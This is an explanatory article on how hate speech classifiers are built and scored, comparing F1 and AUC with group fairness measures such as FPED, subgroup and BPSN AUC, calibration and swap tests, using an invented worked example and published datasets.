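# Fairness measures versus F1 and AUC in debiased hate speech classifiers

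## How hate speech classifiers are built and scored

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates from a post's text whether it attacks people for a group identity such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Social networks, newspapers and researchers use these programs because far more posts appear each day than human moderators could read. Many of the datasets behind them use a broader label, toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. An insult about someone's spelling can therefore be toxic without being hate speech, which must attack a group.

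Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless posts by or about minority groups, a well-documented fault. Early versions of the model that Dixon and colleagues studied gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Researchers have since tried many kinds of debiasing, meaning any change to data, training, thresholds or prompts that aims to shrink performance differences between groups. Debiasing frequently improves measures of group fairness but lowers F1 and AUC, the standard scores for ranking classifiers in the field. To judge whether the classifier got worse or the scores measure the wrong thing, readers need some knowledge of where the posts, labels and scores come from.

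### Collecting and labelling the posts

Hate speech classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled, and it is hard to find enough hateful ones. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and no language or country reached 2%. At that rate, a researcher sampling at random would have to label roughly 140,000 tweets to find a thousand hateful ones.

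Dataset builders search for posts that are likely to be abusive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of doing this. Some builders label a random sample, then use the keywords and user names in its toxic posts to find more. Others start with a list of slurs and heated topics and collect the posts that match. Either way, the base rate, the share of posts labeled toxic, reflects the search method more than the platform. The search terms also become correlated with the toxic label, because the dataset contains few harmless posts that use them.

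Three English datasets recur in the debiasing literature, and each handles the shortage differently.

The Wikipedia Talk comments come from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took 37,611 comments at random and added 78,126 that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Attacks made up 0.9% of the random comments and 16.9% of the added ones. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment, and they agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind much of this work, also asked some 5,000 crowd workers to rate about 160,000 Talk comments for toxicity. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 Talk comments and tested on 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic.

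Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* from a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms and sampled about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained one. Three or more crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The public release contains 1,430 hateful tweets (5.8%), 19,190 offensive ones (77.4%) and 4,163 that are neither (16.8%), according to *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate speech classifiers. Many classifiers need two classes, so researchers have to merge two of the three. *HateCheck* merges offensive with neither, which gives a base rate of 5.8%, while merging hateful with offensive would give 83%. Two papers that report results on the Davidson dataset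 may therefore be testing very different classification tasks.

Civil Comments is the largest of these datasets. According to TensorFlow's *Civil Comments* page, it contains comments from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Raters labelled each comment without seeing the one it replied to. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million of these comments with toxicity labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, and 8.00% of them were toxic. For 450,000 comments, raters also marked which identities the text referred to, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counts as being about gay people even though it contains no listed identity word. Toxicity is a number from 0 to 1, which users conventionally cut at 0.5 to get a yes-or-no label.

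In the identity-labelled comments, the base rate of toxicity differs by group, and much of the later argument depends on this difference. Among comments that mention women, 13.7% are toxic, compared with 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay and lesbian people.

None of the labels is a neutral measurement. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their coders tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. They also suspected that some coders had skimmed, because a tweet attacking the name of the Washington Redskins was labeled as hate speech. The instructions given to raters can also differ from the published definition. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas its annotation scheme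 required only one of the two. Labels can also be wrong more often for one group of speakers than for another, and the best-known case is African American English.

### From labels to a score

Training turns the labelled posts into a formula. The simplest models that Wulczyn and colleagues tried count which strings of one to five characters appear in a comment, give each string a weight, add up the weights and squeeze the total into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the score. Training starts with poor weights and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For a comment with label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and score *s*, the loss is

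−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

A toxic comment with a score of 0.99 adds almost nothing to the training penalty, while one with a score of 0.01 adds a lot. Neural networks replace the sum of weights with a more complex function, but they are typically adjusted using the same kind of penalty. The penalty is averaged over all the training comments and does not refer to groups, so training favors whatever features predict the labels overall.

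The meaning of a classifier's score depends on the labels used to train it. Wulczyn and colleagues compared labels that record the majority verdict, so that a comment seven out of ten raters called an attack gets a 1, with labels that record the share of raters, 0.7 in this case. A model trained on majority verdicts estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on shares estimates the fraction who would. Training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority verdict.

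For a decade the most widely used score came from Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity service, which processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw plans to close it on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective's scores are not calibrated to the actual frequency of toxic posts, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain in their review of the service that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, a balance not found in real comment sections.

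### From a score to a removal

To use a classifier's scores, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a post, and then decide what happens to flagged posts. Raising the threshold spares more harmless posts but lets more toxic ones through. Talk, a commenting tool for news organisations, shipped with a default of 0.8, according to Coral's *Toxic Comments* guide. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 for their own model because, at that threshold, it wrongly flagged as many harmless comments as it missed attacks, so its count of attacks matched the human count. That was sensible because they wanted to measure how common attacks were. A newspaper that deletes comments automatically would have different priorities.

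Sites act on flags in different ways. Some delete flagged posts outright, some queue them for a human moderator, and some send a human only the posts whose scores fall near the cut-off. Dixon and colleagues use these differences to distinguish a biased model from an unfair use of one. Suppose a model scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold. On a site that deletes flagged comments, people can hardly discuss gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner than the rest. If the site publishes reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may not hurt any author. Most of the rest of the literature reports error rates on an assumption close to the first case, that flagged posts are deleted.

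### Who each kind of error hurts

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic post that it misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic posts it misses.

A false positive first harms the author, who loses a harmless post, while a missed attack harms the people it targets, who have to read it and may leave the site. It therefore matters whether "posts from a group" means posts about the group or posts by its members. A post can be both, as when a gay man mentions that he is gay. But an attack on Muslims is usually not written by a Muslim, and a harmless joke in African American English may not mention any group. A classifier that treats every target group evenly could still silence one group of authors far more than another.

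Most published measurements concern target groups, because the text of a post shows whom it mentions but seldom who wrote it. Civil Comments, for example, has no user identifiers. A high false positive rate for posts about gay people means that people lose posts for writing harmlessly on the subject. Many of them will be gay, but others will be relatives, journalists, or people quoting abuse to condemn it.

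A classifier can miss hate speech against a group and also wrongly flag harmless content about that group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. All five under-moderated implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless content about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people.

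### How an identity word comes to signal toxicity

Classifiers do not flag harmless posts at random, and Dixon and colleagues traced the pattern to word frequencies. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, "queer" in 0.30% and 0.06%, and "homosexual" in 0.8% and 0.2%. Other identity words were barely skewed. "Black" occurred in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, "feminist" occurred in 0.05% of both, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

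A line of arithmetic shows what a learning algorithm gets out of this. Toxic comments were about 9.6% of the data. By Bayes' rule, the share of comments with "gay" in them that were toxic is

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

If a classifier could see only whether a comment contained the word "gay", the score that minimised its training loss would be 0.58 for every comment with the word, six times the base rate. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all of these comments, including the 42% that were harmless. The score would accurately reflect the dataset but be useless for judging the sentence "I am a gay man".

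Real models also use the other words in a comment, and the convolutional neural networks that Dixon and colleagues trained can in principle tell "gay people are disgusting" from "gay people are just like everyone else". To learn the difference, they need enough harmless examples. Judging by the percentages, the training data had roughly 640 comments containing "gay", only about 270 of them harmless, and about 25 comments in all containing "transgender". Length added to the problem, because toxic comments tend to be short, and so do plain statements of identity. Errors on such statements add very little to the training loss because the data contains so few of them.

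Changing the source of the data does not remove the problem. Davidson and colleagues found that their model misclassified a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor in a lead role. AlgorithmWatch checked 198 phrases in English, French and German and reported in *Automated moderation tool from Google* that Perspective rated texts with "as a Black person" or "as a gay" as much more likely to be toxic than the same sentences with other descriptions. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 still often relied on group identity terms.

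### Counting errors: accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Take an invented test set of 10,000 comments. In 500 of them the text refers to one particular identity; these are the subgroup. The other 9,500 are the background. Raters have labelled 150 of the subgroup comments and 650 of the background comments toxic, so the base rate is 30% in the subgroup, 6.8% in the background and 8% overall, close to the figures for comments about gay people and for all comments in Civil Comments. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags 90% of the toxic comments in the subgroup and 80% in the background. It also flags 20% of the harmless subgroup comments and 4% of the harmless background comments. Sorting every comment by its label and by the classifier's decision gives a confusion matrix, here with one row for each part of the test set:

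| | Toxic, flagged (true positives) | Toxic, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, left up (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 520 | 130 | 354 | 8,496 |
| Subgroup | 135 | 15 | 70 | 280 |
| All comments | 655 | 145 | 424 | 8,776 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which here is (655 + 8,776) / 10,000, or 94.3%. When toxic comments are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. A program that flags nothing would get 92% here, because 92% of the comments are harmless.

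Precision and recall leave the true negatives out. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, 655 / (655 + 424) = 0.607. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, 655 / (655 + 145) = 0.819, which is the same thing as one minus the FNR. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,310 / 1,879 = 0.697,

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an ordinary average of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.02. The program that flags nothing has an F1 of zero.

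Binary F1 covers only the toxic class and is 0.70 on the invented data. F1 can also be computed for the harmless class, treating harmless as the positive class, which gives 0.969. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.833. Weighted F1 averages them in proportion to class size and comes to 0.947. All of these scores come from the same decisions, and some papers report F1 without specifying the version.

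A high overall F1 can hide poor performance on hate speech. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its F1 on the hate class was 0.51. Its precision on that class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, so it misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech. A macro average over three classes cannot reach 0.90 if one class scores 0.51, so the overall figure must weight the classes by size, and 77% of the tweets were offensive but not hate speech.

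F1 also changes with the base rate, even if the classifier's recall and FPR stay the same. Suppose the invented classifier keeps its recall of 81.9% and overall FPR of 4.6% on a stream where 0.7% of posts are toxic, the average on Twitter in *HateDay*. Out of 10,000 posts, it now catches 57 toxic ones and flags 458 harmless ones, so precision drops to 11% and F1 to 0.20. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar drop in practice. Across many models, average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random day of tweets. The base rate explained only part of this drop. The models also confused offensive posts with hateful ones, and the academic datasets emphasised the wrong targets.

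### AUC

F1 measures a classifier's performance at one threshold, while AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes it across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Borkan and colleagues interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

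Suppose a classifier scores three toxic comments at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is the proportion of toxic-harmless pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. Here that is 11 of 12, or 0.917, because the only misordered pair is the toxic comment at 0.4 and the harmless one at 0.6. If the harmless comment at 0.6 is "I am a gay man", then identity-term bias accounts for the entire error. Replacing each harmless comment with ten copies would not change the AUC, since the proportion of correctly ordered pairs stays the same, but precision at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 2/3 to 1/6.

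AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks posts, so one classifier can score higher than another on AUC and much lower on F1. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written implicit hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues balanced evenly between hateful and non-hateful posts, Perspective had a higher AUC than Amazon's service (82.9% against 79.2%) but a much lower F1 (55.5% against 68.9%). Perspective ranked the posts better, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones at the cut-off the auditors applied. These F1 scores are averages over both classes. The published error rates imply that Perspective's F1 for the hateful class alone is about 39%.

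The invented test set's counts give only one point on the ROC curve, so they don't determine its AUC. They do limit how much the harmless comments about the subgroup can lower it. These are 350 of the 9,200 harmless comments, so they appear in 3.8% of the pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment used to calculate AUC. A classifier that ranked all 350 above every toxic comment but ordered every other pair correctly would have an AUC of 0.962.

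### The gap that the totals hide

In the invented test set, the classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about the subgroup and 4% of other harmless comments, a fivefold difference. The F1 of 0.697 and the accuracy of 94.3% don't show this gap because both are calculated from the bottom row of the table, which combines the 70 wrongly flagged subgroup comments with 354 from the background.

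Computing F1 separately for the subgroup and the background is misleading here. F1 is 0.761 on the subgroup and 0.682 on the background, so the classifier appears to do better on the subgroup, even though it wrongly flags one in five of the harmless comments there. The subgroup's F1 is higher partly because recall is higher and partly because 30% of its comments are toxic. At that base rate, the classifier correctly flags 135 toxic comments and wrongly flags 70 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.66, compared with 0.59 on the background.

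## What the group fairness measures count

The classifier in the running example wrongly flags 20% of the harmless comments about the subgroup and 4% of those in the background. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, searched 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures of such differences in performance between groups. Some compare error rates at one threshold. Others compare rankings, check whether a score means the same thing for every group, or record how far the score moves when the identity word in a post is swapped. One measure can rate a classifier as fair while another rates it as unfair, and no realistic classifier could satisfy certain pairs of measures at once.

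### Error rates at one threshold

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the condition behind most of the error-rate measures. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its decision depends on the group only through the true label. With *Y* for the label (1 for toxic), *Ŷ* for the decision (1 for flagged) and *A* for the group, the condition is

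Equalized odds requires that P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = subgroup) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = background) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the classifier must have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate on the subgroup as on the background.

With *y* = 0 the equation requires equal false positive rates, and with *y* = 1 it requires equal recall, and therefore equal false negative rates. The running example meets neither condition. For the subgroup and the background respectively, its FPRs are 0.20 and 0.04, and its FNRs are 0.10 and 0.20.

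Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people who deserve the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. On a moderated site, the better outcome is for a post to stay up, so equal opportunity would naturally mean equal FPR on harmless posts. Borkan and colleagues use the same name for equal recall on toxic posts, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

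A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, but so does a program that flags nothing or flags at random. Demographic parity, an older condition, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. A perfect classifier would not satisfy it here, because it would flag 30% of the subgroup and 6.8% of the background. Equalised odds also depends only on labels, groups and decisions, so the counts would be identical whether the classifier flagged 70 harmless comments because they contained the word "gay" or because they quoted slurs in order to condemn them.

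Dixon and colleagues turned the condition into two sums over a set *T* of identity terms, the false positive and false negative equality differences:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ| and FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|, over all terms *t* in *T*.

FPR and FNR are the rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on posts containing the term *t*. In the running example the overall FPR is 424 / 9,200 = 0.046 and the overall FNR is 145 / 800 = 0.181. With the subgroup as the only term,

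FPED = |0.046 − 0.200| = 0.154 and FNED = |0.181 − 0.100| = 0.081.

FPED and FNED use absolute differences, so they don't show whether the subgroup's error rate is above or below the overall rate. A classifier that missed more attacks on the subgroup than average, by the same margin, would also have an FNED of 0.081. The overall rate also includes the subgroup's comments, so the difference shrinks as the subgroup makes up more of the data. If half of all harmless comments were about the subgroup, the overall FPR would be 0.12 and FPED would be 0.08, even if the two groups' rates stayed at 0.20 and 0.04.

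Czarnowska and colleagues object that FPED and FNED grow with the number of terms, so results on different term lists are not comparable. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their baseline model. No term can add more than 1, and the list had about 50 terms, so this figure must be a sum over several of their ten training runs. If it covers all ten, the average gap was about 0.15 per term. FPED and FNED also depend on the classification threshold. Dixon and colleagues set it where a model's FPR equals its FNR on ordinary comments, so it differs from model to model.

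Some papers report a ratio of error rates instead. The ratio in the running example is 5. It would also be 5 if the rates were 0.5% and 0.1%, but the classifier would then wrongly flag 4 extra harmless posts per 1,000 in the subgroup, rather than 160.

The accuracy difference is the simplest measure, accuracy on one group minus accuracy on the other. Accuracy here is 83.0% for the subgroup and 94.9% for the background, a difference of 11.9 points. The measure does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, so 85 of either would give the subgroup the same accuracy. It also depends on base rates. A program that flags nothing satisfies equalised odds, but its accuracy is 70% on the subgroup and 93.2% on the background, a larger difference than the biased classifier's.

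### Rankings across all thresholds

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on a threshold, because many sites use scores to sort posts. Their three AUCs differ in which groups the toxic and harmless posts come from.

| Measure | Toxic posts from | Harmless posts from | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Confusion between toxic and harmless posts within the subgroup |
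| BPSN AUC | Background | Subgroup | Harmless subgroup posts that score too high |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup | Background | Toxic subgroup posts that score too low |

In the earlier example of seven comments with an overall AUC of 0.917, the toxic comments scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the two about gay people are the toxic comment at 0.9 and the harmless one at 0.6 ("I am a gay man"). Subgroup AUC is 1, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. BNSP AUC is also 1, because 0.9 is higher than the score of every harmless background comment. Only BPSN AUC is lower, at 0.5, because 0.6 is below the score of one toxic background comment (0.7) and above that of the other (0.4).

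Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap (AEG), which compares like with like. For toxic posts,

Positive AEG = ½ − P(*s* > *s*(subgroup post)),

where *s* is the score and each post is a random toxic one from its group. The negative AEG does the same with harmless posts. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither group tends to outscore the other, and a positive value means that the subgroup's scores run higher. The paper also gives an integral formula whose sign, as printed, is the reverse. Its results follow the version above.

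To find out which measure detects what, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven pairs of score distributions.

| Simulated subgroup, compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scores slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Scores much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C. As B, with more toxic posts in the subgroup | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
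| D. Scores much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E. Toxic and harmless posts poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. Scores more spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. Scores more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In case B every subgroup post scores far too high, but toxic ones still score above harmless ones, so Subgroup AUC stays at 1.0. Garg and colleagues also warn in their survey that a high Subgroup AUC does not mean a model is free of bias. BPSN AUC drops to 0.76 because many harmless subgroup posts now score above toxic background posts. Any threshold that suits the background will produce false positives in the subgroup.

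Only the equality gap clearly reflects the small shift in case A, but its value of 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5, exaggerates the shift's size. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that the equality gap measures how likely one group is to outscore the other, rather than by how much. If scores bunch tightly, a tiny shift can produce a large gap. One threshold could still separate toxic from harmless posts almost perfectly in case A, so whether the shift matters depends on whether a site uses that threshold.

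None of the five measures detects the difference between the subgroup and the background in Case F. The subgroup's scores have the same average as the background's but are more spread out, and the scores of toxic and harmless posts don't overlap. A site whose threshold is slightly too low or too high would still make more mistakes on the subgroup. Borkan and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether that counts as bias and recommend more sensitive measures if it does.

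Real models usually follow the pattern of case B. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective on template sentences such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything". For "homosexual", Subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". For "queer" it was 0.99, but the negative AEG was 0.28, a milder form of case A.

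Papers often average these values over all identity terms. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), a paper on a debiasing method, does this. The average can hide low values for individual terms. If the other 47 terms on the template list averaged 0.99, the early Perspective model's mean BPSN AUC would be 0.96, even though the value for "homosexual" was 0.43.

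### Why pinned AUC was withdrawn

Before these measures, Dixon and colleagues had proposed a single measure, pinned AUC. For each term, they mixed equal numbers of posts containing the term and posts from the whole test set, then computed an ordinary AUC on the mixture. This was meant to "pin" the subgroup to the general distribution, so that a shift in its scores would lower the result. In their simulated example, three groups each had an AUC of 0.93 on their own. Pinned AUC was 0.84 for two of them and 0.79 for the third, whose scores were too high.

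The same team later recommended against pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is a weighted average of four AUCs: Subgroup, BPSN, BNSP, and the AUC of the general sample. Each AUC's weight is its share of the toxic-harmless pairs in the mixture. The four weights are equal on the balanced template set, but in real data the toxic share differs by group, which changes the weights and therefore the pinned AUC.

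Borkan and colleagues tested pinned AUC on the early Perspective model, using the word "gay". The template set had 1,514 sentences with that word, half of them toxic. They deleted half of the harmless ones, which left 1,136 sentences, 66% of them toxic. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 random deletions, although the model had not changed.

The rise follows from the decomposition, because deleting the harmless sentences cuts the weight of BPSN, the one component with a low value, from 25% to about 17%. With the published values for "gay" (Subgroup AUC 0.98, BPSN 0.57, BNSP 1.0) and an assumed 0.95 for the general sample, the weighted average goes from 0.875 to 0.91, almost exactly the reported change. Results would therefore look better than they are for groups whose posts are mostly toxic in the data, the ones most at risk of identity-term bias. The separate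 AUCs avoid this, as cases B and C show.

### Calibration within each group

A score is calibrated for a group if, among that group's posts with a score of 0.6, 60% are toxic. To measure the gap, researchers can sort a group's posts into bins by score and compute

calibration gap = Σ (share of the group's posts in the bin) × |share of the bin that is toxic − mean score in the bin|,

summed over the bins. If the gap is larger for the subgroup and its scores exceed its toxic shares, the score overstates the toxicity of posts about that subgroup. A moderator who treats 0.8 as "probably toxic" would then be wrong more often about them.

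A classifier can be calibrated and still ignore useful information. The word-frequency calculation for the Wikipedia data gave a toxic share of 0.58 for comments containing "gay". A classifier that scored all of those comments 0.58 and every other comment about 0.09 would be perfectly calibrated for both groups on that data. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every comment containing the word, toxic or harmless, and no others. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the same point about lending in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poor areas.

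### Swapping the identity word

The measures so far compare groups of posts. Individual fairness compares a post with a near copy of itself. The usual test replaces the identity word, say "gay" with "straight" in "I am a gay man", and records the change in score. One version, the counterfactual token fairness gap, averages the change over a set *T* of replacement terms:

gap(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*xₜ*)|,

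where *xₜ* is the post *x* with the term *t* put in. Another, the perturbation score range, takes the highest score minus the lowest across all the swaps. Averaging over posts gives one number for the classifier.

Swap tests need no toxicity labels and, unlike group measures, isolate the effect of the word. They do not show whether any score is right, since a classifier that gave every sentence 0.9 would have a gap of zero. They also apply only where the word has a fair substitute. "Go back to Africa" and "go back to Canada" are not equally insulting, so a difference in their scores may be correct. Comments about same-sex marriage that use no listed term, or harmless posts in African American English, offer no word to swap.

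### Why no classifier can satisfy all of them

The conflict between the measures became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups.

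Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with one identity. For any group with base rate *p*,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR).

For the subgroup in the running example, the right-hand side is (0.30/0.70) × (70/135) × 0.90 = 0.20, which matches its FPR. If a classifier had the same precision, 0.60, and the same FNR, 0.20, in both groups, its FPR would have to be 22.9% for the subgroup and 3.9% for the background, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is 5.8 times as large in the subgroup. A classifier can have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups only if the base rates are equal or it makes no false positives.

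Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. Their conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for toxic posts in both groups, and the same average score for harmless posts in both groups. (Their examples are people rather than posts.) All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

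The core of the proof is short. Let *a* be the average score of toxic posts and *b* the average score of harmless ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, which rearranges to

*b* = (1 − *a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If two groups have different base rates but the same *a* and *b*, this can hold only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the running example, if toxic posts had an average score of 0.7 in both groups, calibration would require harmless posts to average 0.13 in the subgroup and 0.02 in the background. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can roughly meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies whether people or software assign the scores.

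Base rates in Civil Comments differ widely between groups, so the theorem applies. For comments about gay and lesbian people, the negative AEG of a calibrated but imperfect score will tend to be above zero, and reducing that gap to zero will make the score less well calibrated.

### The base-rate objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that error-rate gaps are poor evidence of unfairness. Suppose a score gave the exact probability that each post is toxic, given its text, and a site removed every post above 0.5. Every post would face the same standard, but a group with more posts in the doubtful range above 0.5 would still lose more of its harmless posts, because some doubtful posts are harmless. They argue that fairness depends on what happens at the cut-off, while an error rate averages over posts far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

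Corbett-Davies and Goel show on the COMPAS data how equal error rates can mislead. The score ranked black and white defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the FPR was much higher for black defendants. They then made the scores of black defendants less precise by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. By the time the FPRs were equal, the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A subgroup's FPR can also fall without any change in how the classifier treats its comments. In the running example, adding 350 bland, low-scoring comments about the subgroup would halve its FPR from 20% to 10%, but the classifier would still flag the same 70 comments. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that a group's higher FPR does not prove that any one member ran an unfair risk of error.

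The FPR measures a burden, whatever its cause. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the expected difference in penalty between harmless members of two groups is the extra penalty times the difference in FPR. On a site that deletes flagged posts, people who write harmlessly about the subgroup lose 16 more posts per hundred than other people do, even if nobody set a harsher standard for them.

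The objection also carries less weight for posts than for defendants. A judge at a bail hearing can't know what a defendant will do next year, but a moderator can read the whole post. No one who reads "I am a gay man" would put its risk at 58%. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data, the infra-marginality problem shrinks as a classifier becomes more accurate. The problem can't disappear in practice, because raters agreed only moderately on the Wikipedia comments. But when a classifier gives high scores to plain statements of identity, most of the resulting gap comes from bad estimates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel defend only scores that use all the available information.

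A study at Google tried to separate the two causes. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, examined a production classifier that acts against content breaking a product policy. Harmless content from two user groups had FPRs 5.3 and 2.18 times those of everyone else. Several people had rated each item, and the average rating served as a measure of difficulty: an item just under the policy line was hard for people too. Beutel and colleagues compared FPRs only between items of similar difficulty, using

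gap = Σ *pₐ* × [FPR(subgroup, *a*) − FPR(others, *a*)],

where *a* is a band of average ratings and *pₐ* its weight. The first term in the brackets is the subgroup's FPR within that band. The group did have more borderline items, and this explained part of the gap but not all of it. The method assumes that the raters themselves were unbiased.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that their argument fails if the labels are wrong more often for one group, and weakens if a decision harms people outside the group concerned. Both limits matter for hate speech, because raters' errors can differ by dialect, and a wrongly deleted post and a missed attack may hurt different people. An FPR gap is therefore good evidence of who bears a classifier's mistakes but weak evidence of why. To find the cause, researchers need BPSN AUC, swap tests or a comparison at equal difficulty.

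### Small groups and confidence intervals

Every one of these measures is an estimate from a sample, and the samples for minority groups are small. The subgroup's FPR in the running example comes from 350 harmless comments. The standard error of the gap with the background is

√(0.20 × 0.80/350 + 0.04 × 0.96/8,850) = 0.021,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 20 points around the gap of 16. The sign is not in doubt, but the size is.

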